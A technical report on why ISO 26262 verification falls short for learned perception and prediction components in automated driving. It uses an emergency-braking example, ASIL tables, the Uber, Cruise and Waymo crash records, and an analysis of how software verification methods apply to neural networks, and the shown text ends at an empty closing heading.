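# Validating learned components in automated driving when their models are insufficient

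## Learned components in driving systems and what ISO 26262 asks for

Modern cars carry software that brakes, steers or accelerates in response to sensor data. Some of that software consists of learned components, which get their behaviour from training on data instead of from rules written by an engineer. A pedestrian detector, for example, is trained on a large collection of labelled images. Validating a learned component means checking that the finished product, built as specified, keeps people safe on real roads. This is hard because the specification rests on a simplified model of the world. The model may hold in nearly all traffic but fail in the rest, where a car with no broken part or programming error can still hurt someone. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, deals mainly with broken parts and programming errors.

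### Who is driving

Engineers describe how driver and car share the driving with the six-level scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed, as adaptive cruise control does when it holds a gap to the car ahead, and a Level 2 feature controls both at once. The human is still the driver at all three levels. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, counts anyone who is expected to pay attention as still driving.

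From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system does not need a person to take over, but it works only within its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. Level 5 has no such limits.

Automatic emergency braking, the running example from here on, is outside SAE International's scale of driving automation because it acts only briefly, when a crash threatens, and does not change the driver's role. At Levels 3 to 5, however, crash avoidance is one of the automated system's functions.

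### From sensor to brake

*Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012) describes what happens between a sensor reading and the car braking. Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues wrote it at TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, and the parts supplier Bosch. Their example is an emergency brake that relies on radar alone and should activate if and only if a collision with another vehicle is unavoidable.

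The system first uses radar echoes to estimate where the reflecting objects are and how fast they move. It then interprets the echoes, identifying a cluster as a car, for example, or a line as a guard rail. Finally, it predicts how the vehicles could move and brakes if no remaining path would avoid the crash.

Each step needs assumptions, and the need is clearest in prediction. Spanfelner and colleagues point out that if the designers relied on physical limits alone, the system could predict a collision with certainty only several hundred milliseconds before it happened. At 50 km/h a car covers about seven metres in half a second, and even hard braking on a dry road needs more than ten metres to stop it. To brake early enough to be of much use, the system needs assumptions about drivers' reaction times, the state of the tyres and what other vehicles will probably do, and these will sometimes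 be false. Older aids such as antilock brakes had an easier task because they depend on physical models of the car's own motion, which Spanfelner and colleagues regard as complete enough to show that the design behaves safely.

Learned components are used mostly in the interpretation step. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, explain why through the difficulty of specifying how to recognise a pedestrian. Nobody can write down conditions that all pedestrians meet and nothing else does. People themselves seem to need examples as well as rules for such categories, so engineers have turned to training on examples. Training also suits prediction, since how a pedestrian will move is no easier to write down than what a pedestrian looks like.

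### Braking for nothing, or not braking

An emergency brake can err by braking when nothing is in the way (a false positive) or by failing to brake for a real obstacle (a false negative). The radar system that Spanfelner and colleagues describe might mistake a drinks can or a gully cover for a car, because a radar that does not measure height has little information to distinguish them. The car then brakes hard on an open road, and the driver behind may run into it.

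For any given detector, lowering the false positive rate raises the false negative rate, and vice versa. In a made-up example, the interpretation step scores each sensor pattern by how much it resembles an obstacle, and the system brakes when the score passes a threshold *t*. Harmless patterns score 0 on average and real obstacles 3, both normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The two distributions overlap, so no threshold eliminates both errors. The false positive rate is 1 − Φ(*t*) and the false negative rate is Φ(*t* − 3), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The last column of the table gives the false negative rate of a better detector, for which real obstacles score 4 on average.

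| Threshold *t* | False positives (both detectors) | False negatives | False negatives, better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 50% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 84.1% | 50% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of obstacles detected against the share of false positives, with one point per threshold. Even with a better detector, which has a better curve, the designer still has to choose a point that trades missed obstacles against false positives. Spanfelner and colleagues base much of their case on this trade-off, arguing that it remains even though optimisation may shift the curve a little.

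A low false positive rate can also be misleading, because most of the road is empty most of the time. A detector that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, and at a false positive rate of 0.13% it would report about 47 phantom obstacles. A designer can require several detections in a row before the car brakes, but waiting uses up the time that early detection gained. Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020) describe the same problem in city buses in *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*. Standing passengers fall over easily, so a bus may have to brake more gently and therefore sooner. They cite early work in which unsupported passengers lost their balance at an average deceleration of 0.13 g. They warn that a system that reacts faster may inherently produce more false positives, and they recommend establishing an acceptable rate.

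Whether a missed obstacle or a false detection is worse depends on who is driving. With an attentive human at the wheel, a missed obstacle leaves the car about as safe as it would be without the system, while a false detection creates a new danger. That is a reason to set the detection threshold high. The same threshold could be deadly in a Level 4 car, which has no driver to catch the missed obstacles.

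Regulators care a good deal about misses. The US rule *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) requires all new light vehicles to have emergency braking for pedestrians as well as vehicles. The tests involve speeds of up to 90 mph towards other vehicles and 45 mph towards pedestrians. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) moved to delay the deadline (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the date would move from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's administrator said the reason was that the technology had not progressed as much as expected.

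### What ISO 26262 asks a manufacturer to do

ISO 26262 first appeared in November 2011 as the car industry's version of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. The first edition covered passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. The second, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), added trucks, buses and motorcycles.

The work starts with a hazard analysis. A hazard is a potential source of harm at the level of the whole vehicle, such as excessive braking. Analysts combine it with a situation in which it might occur, say a busy motorway with a car close behind, and the combination is a hazardous event. They then rate the event on three scales, which Becker and colleagues reproduce from the standard:

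| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
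| 4 | (none) | High probability | (none) |

Exposure rates how likely the car is to be in the situation, not how often the system fails. Analysts have to avoid describing situations in too much detail, because any situation becomes rare if it is specified narrowly enough, and the low exposure class would then make the ASIL too low.

The three classes together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which runs from A to D and sets how rigorous development must be. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the class numbers gives the same result: 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the sum is below 7 or any class is 0, the event needs only ordinary quality management (QM). An analyst might rate sudden full braking on the motorway as S2, E4 and C3, which add up to 9, or ASIL C. This falls within the B to C range in the industry guideline that Becker and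 colleagues quote for excessive braking in light vehicles.

For emergency braking on a bus, they assigned ratings from A to C, depending on the hazard. Buses meet more pedestrians than cars do and would hit them harder, but having a trained professional driver improved the controllability class, which largely offset the effect on the ratings. They note that this offset may not hold at Levels 4 and 5, where there may be no trained operator. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, likewise call controllability, which rates how well people can avert the harm, potentially problematic for vehicles without a crew.

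The analysts derive a safety goal, a top-level safety requirement, from each hazard. For the emergency brake, one goal is to prevent unintended activation. Each goal takes the highest ASIL among the hazards it covers, and all requirements derived from the goal inherit that ASIL. Engineers break the goal into functional safety requirements, which specify what the system must do regardless of technology, then into technical requirements, and finally into hardware and software requirements. "Prevent unintended activation" might become "do not brake unless the system has detected an obstacle" and, at a lower level, a condition on radar echoes.

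The ASIL then determines how strongly the standard recommends each development method. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 methods for software alone, including coding guidelines, design reviews and measures of how much of the code the tests exercise.

All this follows the V-model, named after the shape of its diagram. Engineers write specifications down the left side, from safety goals through system design and software architecture to single modules, with the code at the bottom. They test up the right side in the opposite order, starting with modules, then the integrated software, then the system, and finally the vehicle against its safety goals. Each specification on the left sets the pass criteria for the test across from it on the right.

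### Failures with a fault and failures without one

The standard covers two kinds of failure. Random hardware failures occur when a part breaks, such as a solder joint cracking. No one can predict when a particular joint will fail, but there is enough data on such parts to estimate a failure rate, so the standard treats these failures probabilistically. Systematic faults are mistakes in requirements, design or code, and they recur whenever the same conditions do. The standard relies on rigorous development to address them. Salay and Czarnecki state the underlying principle that software developed with adequate rigour leaves an acceptable residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all safety measures. This principle does not require measuring the software's error rate.

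The drinks can fits neither description, because the radar works and the code meets its specification, yet the car brakes for a piece of litter. ISO 26262 covers only hazards from "malfunctioning behaviour". Koopman and Widen trace this term to a definition based on design intent, under which a system malfunctions when it fails or behaves in a way its designers did not intend. They point out the implicit assumption that a system that carries out its design intent perfectly will be safe. One can argue that the can falls under the definition, since no designer intended the car to brake for cans. Spanfelner and colleagues wanted the second edition to cover such cases. A working draft for the third edition still excludes "nominal performance", which is how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. Two separate documents, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, address the matter instead.

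Verification checks that a product meets its specification, while validation checks that a product built to that specification achieves its safety goals in real use. Suppose the specification requires the system to brake when it detects a certain pattern of echoes ahead and cannot steer around the source. A tester who plays in that pattern and sees the brakes come on has verified the function. If a can on the road produces the same pattern, the brakes also come on, which is correct under the specification. The mistake is in using the pattern of echoes to stand for a vehicle, and testers can find it only by checking the behaviour against the safety goal, with real cans on real roads or a good simulation of them.

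ISO 26262 has a safety validation phase at the top of the V, which Spanfelner and colleagues read as covering failures caused by insufficient models. For hardware, they found that failure rates offer a way to handle what engineers cannot know about an individual part. They found no comparable method for models that leave out something important about traffic, either in ISO 26262 or in the other standards they considered relevant. A manufacturer in 2012 thus had to show that an emergency brake met its safety goal, but the standard named no method for dealing with the model on which the brake depended. The candidates that have appeared since are newer standards, requirements on training data, searches for dangerous scenarios, statistical road testing, monitors that run in the car, and structured safety arguments. The rest of this report examines how far each of them makes up for the missing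 methods, which depends first on the ways in which a model can fall short.

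## How a model can be insufficient

Engineers use the word "model" for two things, which Spanfelner and colleagues distinguish at the start of their 2012 analysis. The distinction helps locate the mistake when a driving system causes harm even though nothing in it has broken.

### System models and deductive models

A system model describes what the system does. Formally, it is a collection of mappings *f*: *I* → *O* from inputs to outputs. For the radar emergency brake, *I* could be the set of all patterns of radar echoes and *O* the two commands "brake" and "do not brake". A sentence in a requirements document is a rough system model, and the finished code is a very detailed one. Development produces a hierarchy of these models, with the safety goals at the top.

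A deductive model is the knowledge and assumptions that engineers use to derive one level of the stack from the level above. If A is the upper level and B the lower, the deductive model *F*: A → B relates the inputs and outputs of A to those of B, and each function in A to a function in B. An input at the upper level might be "a vehicle ahead", which at the lower level is a cluster of echoes at some distance and closing speed, because somebody decided that such a cluster would stand for a vehicle. Even the goals at the top of the stack rest on assumptions. For example, "the airbag must open in an accident" assumes that an open airbag protects people better than a closed one, which is true on average but false in some accidents.

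Spanfelner and colleagues call a deductive model complete if every input, output and function of one level has a counterpart at the other. They say the model should also be uniquely defined, or the development step will be ambiguous. They accept that a deductive model need not always be complete, but it should at least be surjective (the paper prints "subjective") onto the inputs of the system model below, meaning that every input the system can receive corresponds to something at the level above. Otherwise the system will receive inputs for which nobody has derived a response.

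A complete model can still be a bad one. Part of *F* turns a real situation *s* into a sensor input *F*(*s*). If *g*(*s*) is the right action in that situation, the program *f* behaves correctly if *f*(*F*(*s*)) = *g*(*s*) for every *s*. Such a program exists only if all situations with the same sensor input require the same action. If two situations produce the same input but require different actions, every program gets at least one of them wrong, however carefully engineers write and test it.

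### Oversimplified models

All models merge situations to reduce complexity. A model is oversimplified when it merges situations that the system needs to tell apart. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate this with a court case about an airbag whose designers had used a certain acceleration to represent an accident. According to the paper, a pothole caused the same acceleration, and the airbag fired, leading to an accident.

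The judgment differs in some details. *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* is a decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) of 16 June 2009 (VI ZR 107/08) on a carmaker's liability for misfiring airbags. On 24 April 2003, two side airbags went off on the driver's side of a BMW 330d. The driver said he had hit a pothole or swerved onto the unpaved shoulder. He claimed that the airbags had injured his carotid artery and so caused a stroke, not a crash.

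The technical core of the story is accurate. The lower court, relying on an expert, had found that hard blows to the underbody set off vibrations very similar to the pulse of a crash. It ruled out a manufacturing defect because the airbag system had behaved as designed. The carmaker had already recalled the previous model in May 1999 to install new control software to prevent such misfires. It fitted the claimant's car with a further revised version and wrongly believed the danger was gone.

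The expert also described a remedy: mounting ultrasonic sensors around the car and having the system check for contact with an object before firing. In the notation above, that would change *F*, the information that reaches the program, whereas the new software had changed only *f*. The lower court had excused the carmaker because such sensors were costly and not the state of the art. The Bundesgerichtshof rejected that reasoning because industry custom can lag behind what is technically possible. It sent the case back for new findings without deciding whether the carmaker was liable.

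Spanfelner and colleagues think that most oversimplifications do little damage. Only a narrow band of accelerations, between gentle jolts that are clearly harmless and violent ones that are clearly crashes, is ambiguous. The designers set the threshold within that band and optimise it for the safety goal. Whether the band is narrow enough depends on how often real driving falls into it, and the airbag case shows that even a mature model can be wrong there.

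### Probabilistic models

When the sensors cannot distinguish between two situations, designers can add indicators that raise the estimated probability of one of them. Spanfelner and colleagues call the result a probabilistic model and treat it as a special case of oversimplification. The ultrasonic sensor would be such an indicator if things other than crashes could also set it off.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one strong jolt in a hundred comes from a real side crash. The contact sensor responds in 95% of these crashes and in 1% of the other jolts, for instance when a branch brushes the door. If a jolt and a contact signal coincide, the probability of a crash is

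0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 49%.

The indicator raises the probability from 1% to 49%, which is still not enough to settle the question. The calculation also needs three figures measured on real roads, and Spanfelner and colleagues found no commonly accepted data of this kind for judgements about traffic.

### Underspecified models

For some tasks, such as recognising pedestrians, engineers know that a relation exists but have only samples of it. They choose a class of functions with adjustable parameters and tune the parameters until the outputs fit the samples. Machine learning works this way, as do older methods such as design by experiments. Spanfelner and colleagues call these models underspecified, because nothing specifies the right answer between or beyond the samples.

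They illustrate the danger with a straight line fitted to samples from a sine curve. If *x* runs from −0.5 to 0.5, for example, the least-squares line for sin *x* is *y* = 0.975*x*.

| *x* | Line | sin *x* | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.244 | 0.247 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.488 | 0.479 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.841 | 0.134 |
| 2 | 1.950 | 0.909 | 1.041 |
| 3 | 2.926 | 0.141 | 2.785 |

Within the sampled range, the line is off by less than 0.01, so it would pass any test on new samples from that range. At *x* = 3 it is off by about 2.8, because the curve has turned downwards while the line keeps rising. A more flexible function does not fix this. The best cubic fits the sampled range about 250 times more closely than the line, but it is still off by about 1.6 at *x* = 3.

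Engineers can analyse an oversimplified model in advance, for example by asking which events other than a crash would shake a car in the same way. Spanfelner and colleagues argue that no such analysis is possible for an underspecified model, even in theory, because the model does not exist until the tuning is finished. Thousands of hours of labelled driving video still cover only a tiny part of what a camera can see. This gap also undermines most of the verification that ISO 26262 requires.

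Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), engineers at the Japanese parts supplier DENSO, observe in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* that developers usually split one body of data into a training part and a test part. The two parts resemble each other, but developers don't know how either relates to the data the car will meet in operation. They think developers can improve on this by specifying the test data in advance. The missing design specification is a harder problem. They call it "essential and unavoidable" because engineers use training precisely where they cannot write the parameters by hand.

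### All three in one brake

The radar brake's model combines these weaknesses. A complete model would need a one-to-one correspondence between traffic scenes and radar echoes. There are infinitely many scenes, so the designers work from a sample, which leaves the model underspecified. The model is also oversimplified, because it treats drinks cans and cars as the same, and its predictions depend on assumptions that are likely but not certain to hold.

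The safety goal in Spanfelner and colleagues' example is to avoid braking when no unavoidable collision is impending. A false positive, such as braking for the can, violates this goal. A false negative defeats the purpose of the brake but does not violate the goal, although Spanfelner and colleagues mistakenly write that it might. The distinction matters because a manufacturer that tests only for unintended braking could meet the goal with a brake that never activates.

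The designers could make the brake respond only to moving objects, but it would then ignore stationary cars as well as cans, which would change what the product does. Or they could estimate how often a can lies at the critical angle and distance while the car approaches at the critical speed, and tolerate the error if this combination is rare enough.

### Three failures on the road

Official reports on three crashes are detailed enough to show which assumption failed. In the best documented crash, a test car of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), includes the system's record of how it classified her. The system had reported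 no sensor or system failure on that trip.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane and standing still, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
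| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted paths from an object's class and its earlier positions. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded the earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was moving sideways across the road. It did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from her measured speed, but only if it had steadily classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

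The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding the collision would have required braking harder than the system's limit of 7 m/s². Uber had programmed the system to wait one second before responding in such cases, because the company was worried about false alarms. The car was still travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian.

The prediction rules were oversimplified. They predicted the same path for a cyclist riding along a lane as for a person wheeling a bicycle across it, and the same path for a fixed object as for a moving one that the system had not yet recognised. The unstable classification also suggests an underspecified model, although the NTSB did not establish why the classifier failed. The company knew about the situation missing from its model. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained its operators to expect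 people crossing between junctions.

Uber later allowed for such crossings and kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The NTSB named the probable cause as the human operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, but would not have changed the system's assumptions.

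On 23 March 2023, a driverless car run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise drove into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), filed with NHTSA, the car at first detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one. The software kept predicting the front section's motion and assumed that the rear would follow it. When the bus slowed, the car braked too late.

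The software wrongly assumed that the front section would continue as expected once it was out of sight. This assumption comes closest to a probabilistic model. The front section's earlier motion was decent evidence of where the bus was going, but the software gave it more weight than the visible braking of the rear section. Because the two sections are joined, the front slows when the rear does. A software release on 12 January introduced the fault, which was present in all 300 of the company's systems. Cruise installed a correction two days after the crash.

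Waymo had a comparable failure in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck in the centre turn lane was pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane, where a Waymo car hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. No one was hurt. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, the software could mispredict the motion of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle and did not track behind the vehicle pulling it.

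Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the company's public account, cites a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks as the cause. Neither document states what the software assumed. Most likely, it expected a towed vehicle to line up behind its tow truck, which would be an oversimplification because it doesn't distinguish ordinary towing from towing at an angle. If the prediction came from a learned component, the model was also underspecified, and towing at an angle was probably rare or absent in the samples. Waymo left the recall form's field for the cause blank, as Cruise had done.

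Every car with the same software shares the same wrong assumption, so a second Waymo car could repeat the first one's mistake within minutes. Waymo called the situation exceptionally rare, and its cars had driven over 10 million miles without a human driver by the time of the recall. Its cars have since continued to fail without a broken part. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that set off again before a school bus had switched off its signals, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that slowed but did not stop for a flooded lane.

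### What is peculiar to neural networks

In ISO 21448, a functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a technical limit that can contribute to hazardous behaviour without any fault. Some of these weaknesses have nothing to do with deep learning. Airbags, for example, misfired long before cars contained neural networks. Four engineers at Bosch tried to identify the weaknesses that do. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) lists 14 "safety concerns", each a possible source of a functional insufficiency.

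One example is a network whose training data lacks a certain design of stop sign. This gap is the safety concern. An unfamiliar sign of that design on the road is the triggering condition, which activates the insufficiency, and the network fails to recognise the sign. The car may then fail to stop. If the network confuses the sign with another one that also requires stopping, no hazard arises.

| Group | Safety concerns | Specific to deep learning? |
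|---|---|---|
| Open world | Limits on how far anyone can specify the ODD; data that cover it incompletely; change over time | No |
| Data preparation | Leakage between training and test data; poor labels; biased data; data from a different domain | Yes |
| Network characteristics | Side effects of design choices in training; unreliable measures of uncertainty; brittleness; incomprehensibility | Yes |
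| Analysis and evaluation | Mismatch between intention, specification and implementation; metrics that ignore safety; unknown predictions in rare cases | No |

By this count, eight of the fourteen are specific to deep learning, which is probably too many. Biased samples, or samples recorded with a different sensor, would also spoil a hand-tuned model, and the straight line above has this problem. The data concerns apply to every underspecified model, though deep learning depends on data far more than older methods did.

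Brittleness is more plausibly specific to neural networks. The line fails far from its samples, so we have some idea where to look for failures. A neural network can fail very close to its samples, when a small change to an image changes the output but not the image's meaning. In one experiment that Abrecht and colleagues cite, researchers pasted a guitar onto a picture of a monkey, and the network then detected a person. Brittleness can also make an object flicker in and out of detection from one video frame to the next. The record from Tempe shows similar changes in classification, but the NTSB did not trace them to a neural network.

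Incomprehensible models cannot be corrected in the same way as oversimplified ones. An engineer who sees that a model treats acceleration as a sign of a crash can list other causes of acceleration, such as potholes. But a neural network learns its own features during training, and people cannot interpret most of them, so engineers have no readable assumption to challenge. The network's confidence scores help little, because the usual ones assume that every object belongs to one of a fixed set of classes, and they cannot be read as the probability that the network is right. The standard way of scoring errors during training also treats mistaking a person for road as no worse than mistaking a bus for a truck.

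The catalogue covers only perception. The Cruise and Waymo failures were in prediction, so a developer who worked through all 14 concerns for a camera network might not have found either.

### Whether better technology can remove them

Spanfelner and colleagues consider these weaknesses "fundamental and not avoidable", however much sensors and computing power improve. They argue that no model of other people's behaviour will ever be complete enough to prevent misbehaviour in all circumstances.

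Each weakness looks quite avoidable on its own. The expert in the airbag case knew of a sensor that could prevent the misfires. Cruise and Waymo changed their software within weeks, and Uber's revised system avoided the Tempe crash in simulation. A radar that measures height, or an added camera, would solve the problem for most drinks cans. So the claim can only apply to the whole set of weaknesses, including those nobody has found yet.

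Their argument from the trade-off between false positives and false negatives does not establish even that, because a better detector can make both errors rare even though the trade-off remains. For the first made-up detector in the previous section, with the threshold halfway between the average scores of harmless patterns and real obstacles, each error rate is 6.7%. If better sensors widened the gap between those averages from 3 points to 10, each rate would fall to about 3 in 10 million. At ten decisions a second, that is roughly one phantom obstacle in 100 hours.

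The dummy cars that developers use for testing provide a better argument. They do no damage in a collision but look like real cars to the sensor, so *F*(*s*) is the same for both. More computing power cannot distinguish identical inputs. A different sensor might tell the dummy from the real car, though someone could presumably build a dummy to fool that sensor too.

The claim is most convincing for prediction. Two pedestrians waiting at the kerb may be identical in everything a sensor could measure, even if one of them will step out a second later, because that pedestrian has not yet decided to. If one such pedestrian in a thousand steps out, a car that brakes hard for all of them does so unnecessarily 999 times, but a car that brakes for none may kill the one who steps out.

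A car can get around this weakness by driving more slowly. Braking at 7 m/s², it needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 5 metres from 30 km/h, so at the lower speed it can wait longer before it has to predict anything. A car driven slowly enough would hardly need to predict at all, but hardly anyone would want to ride in it. The weakness is therefore unavoidable for a car that travels at useful speeds among people. This claim is narrower than the one Spanfelner and colleagues made, but it covers every product in question.

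Even a model that was complete at release would not stay complete, because the world changes. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which nobody foresaw and which many training sets lack, so a detector would generally mistake their riders for pedestrians. They add that this residual risk from the unknown affects every automated driving system, with or without neural networks.

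If some errors will always remain, a model should be judged by how often they cause harm. Spanfelner and colleagues therefore call a deductive model adequate when the probability of residual errors is acceptably low. They leave it to manufacturers, and ideally the whole industry, to decide how low that should be.

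## Why ISO 26262 verification misses these failures

Under ISO 26262, engineers derive a chain of specifications, each from the one above it, and check every step, so a system that passes all the checks should meet the top-level safety goal. If a model is insufficient, the system can fail to meet that goal even when everyone does the checks properly. Sometimes a link in the chain is wrong and the checks do not test it. With a trained network, a link is usually missing.

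### Following a safety goal down the V

Spanfelner and colleagues describe what verification has to establish at each level. Let A be the upper specification and B the lower one, related by the deductive model *F*. B may add detail, but it must not contradict A or introduce new behaviour. In symbols, for every input *x* of A,

*f*_B(*F*(*x*)) = *F*(*f*_A(*x*)).

Translating the input and then applying the lower function must give the same result as applying the upper function and then translating its output. Reviews, simulations, tests and formal proofs are ways to check this.

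The check assumes that *F* is correct. For the radar brake, A's inputs might be "vehicle ahead" and "road clear", which *F* translates into the presence and absence of a certain pattern of echoes. The equation holds for both inputs, so the step passes. The check never covers the drinks can, because A contains only the words "road clear" and not an actual road with litter on it.

A camera-based pedestrian brake that uses a trained network has the same safety goal of preventing unintended activation. The system requirement might be to brake only for a person in the car's path. The software requirements would then have to state which images contain a person, which nobody can specify. Engineers can only require a network with a certain number of layers that takes an image and returns boxes with scores. Nothing in the specifications from that level down concerns pedestrians, and the same code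 trained on other images would detect deer or traffic signs. Spanfelner and colleagues call these lower levels general purpose. They become specific to the application only when training sets the parameters, by which time much of the software already exists.

The samples serve as a partial specification. They are also the only source of acceptance criteria, so software that handles them correctly counts as correct, even if the car brakes unnecessarily. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) add in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that training does not replace verification. A trained network is correct by construction on its training set, up to the limits of the network and the learning algorithm, but this tells us little about how it handles other inputs.

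### Testing every neuron

Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tester who checks every neuron of an untrained network, as code coverage criteria require. A typical neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. If the weights are 2 and −1 and the constant is 1, inputs of 3 and 4 should give 3. Inputs of 1 and 4 give a sum of −1, so the output should be 0. These two tests exercise every statement and both branches of the neuron's code. If all neurons run the same code, two tests are enough for full code coverage of a network of any size.

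Testing the neurons is worthwhile, since a network with broken neurons is useless. But the same tests would pass before training, after training, or after training on wrong labels. Likewise, tests of the learning algorithm can show that it reduces the error on the training samples as designed, but not that a network trained on those samples will recognize pedestrians.

ISO 26262 verification can work for some neural networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a case in which the right answer is formally defined and the inputs take only discrete values. Engineers can then verify the network exhaustively against its requirements by running every allowed input, comparing each output with the right answer and correcting any errors. They cannot do this for a camera network. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has 256^10,000 possible versions, or about 10^24,082,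 and no formal definition determines which of them show a pedestrian.

Salay and colleagues think that part of the chain can be preserved. Engineers can trace a general requirement such as "identify pedestrians" to a hazard. They can also specify what data they need and check the collected data against that specification, using coverage as a proxy for completeness, as in ordinary software testing. The remaining gap is the step from the network's behaviour on that data to its behaviour on all other inputs, and the safety goal depends on that step.

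### What remains of the software methods

Salay and colleagues counted 75 techniques in Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software development. They assessed whether the 34 that apply to individual software units would work on a learned component, either unchanged or with adaptation. About 40% of the 34 did not apply at all. Many of the rest treat the unit as a black box, so it doesn't matter how it was built. However, most of the highly recommended techniques that apply unchanged belong to the ASILs for lower-risk hazards.

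Salay and Czarnecki reviewed Part 6 again in 2018 and counted 83 methods. Their total appears to differ from the earlier one because the earlier count left out the eight coding guidelines. The table summarises Salay and Czarnecki's judgments on the methods most affected.

| Methods (number) | Use on a learned component |
|---|---|
| Coding guidelines (8) | Not directly relevant, though low complexity, clear diagrams and naming conventions can make a model easier to interpret |
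| Notations for unit design (4) | Already in use |
| Principles for unit design (10) | Poor fit; examples are limits on pointers and a ban on recursion |
| Verification of units (8) | Walk-throughs and inspections need a model that people can read; most of the others need new tools |
| Unit tests (5) | Interface and resource tests apply; fault injection needs adapting; tests against requirements reach only as far as the requirements do; comparing a design model with its code does not apply |
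| Ways to derive test cases (4) | Apply where there is at least a partial specification |
| Code coverage measures (3) | Need substitutes, such as the share of neurons that the tests activate |
| Error detection and handling (10) | Mostly apply, some only within a partial specification |

They also calculated how much verification and testing depends on two things a neural network usually lacks: a specification and an inner structure that people can interpret. For each ASIL *a*, the score is

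*S*(*a*) = Σ *C*(*m*) *R*(*m*, *a*) / Σ *R*(*m*, *a*),

where the sums run over the methods *m*. *C* is 1 if the method still works and 0 if it does not, and *R* is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. They then averaged the scores over the four ASILs.

| What the component has | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable structure, no specification | 50% | 52% |
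| Specification, no interpretable structure | 26% | 97% |

Salay and Czarnecki did not score a component that lacks both, as deep networks that recognise pedestrians usually do. Such a component cannot retain more methods than one that lacks only one of them, so at most 26% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods would remain.

In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020) object that these figures from the earlier analysis measure only whether a method can be carried out. They report that 70% of the highly recommended unit-level techniques are usable directly or after adaptation, but point out that nobody assessed how well these techniques catch the failures peculiar to machine learning. This matters because a fully applicable technique, such as the neuron tests, can still find nothing of interest.

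The way the standard treats failed tests also suits learned components poorly. Salay and Czarnecki read Part 6 as treating every failed test as serious at every ASIL, since programmers can eliminate all errors on inputs they know about. A trained network nearly always gets some of its test images wrong. A very low but non-zero error rate would be acceptable for a hardware part.

### What the analysts recommend

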